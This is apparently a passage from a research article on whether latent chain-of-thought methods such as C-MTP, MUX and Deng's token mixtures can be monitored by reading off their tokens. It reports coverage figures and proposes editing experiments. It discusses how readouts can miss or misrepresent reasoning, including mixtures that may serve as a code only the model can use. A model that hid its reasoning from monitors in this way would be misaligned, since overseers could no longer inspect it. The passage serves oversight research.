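C-MTP and SuperThoughts are easy to monitor because they select ordinary tokens before combining them, so a program can save those tokens and print the whole reasoning chain as text. For C-MTP, the printed order might include information that was missing from the model's input, since "10 − 3" and "3 − 10" have the same average.

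With MUX, a list of top tokens would be misleading because it would consist mostly of the first numbers in the equations and leave out the results. The default weights favour the beginning of each step, so a perfect readout of "5+3=8" would give "5" the largest weight and "8", the result, the smallest.

A longer list is more informative. On GSM8K, the five most probable tokens at each latent step included 68.6% of the tokens in the corresponding written step, compared with 12.5% for CODI. On the smallest-total task, they included 90.4% of the reachable totals. Five tokens can cover that many only if few steps had many more than five reachable totals, so the result doesn't show how readable a large search would be. The readout is also incomplete in principle, because the next step receives the full hidden state, not just the part that the vocabulary can express.

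Deng's mixtures have a different problem. The model receives only the weighted average, so a program can record every token and weight that went into it. But the training doesn't require those tokens to resemble the words of the solution, as long as the model can continue from them. Two words with large weights might be alternatives, parts of a summary or a code that only the model can use, and we can't tell which from the weights alone.

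Editing a mixture would show whether its readable contents guide the model. After a step such as "5+3=8", a researcher could replace "8" with "9" in the vector and see whether the next calculation starts from 9. Yerram and colleagues observed something similar in C-MTP's failed solutions, where the model continued from its own wrong numbers.
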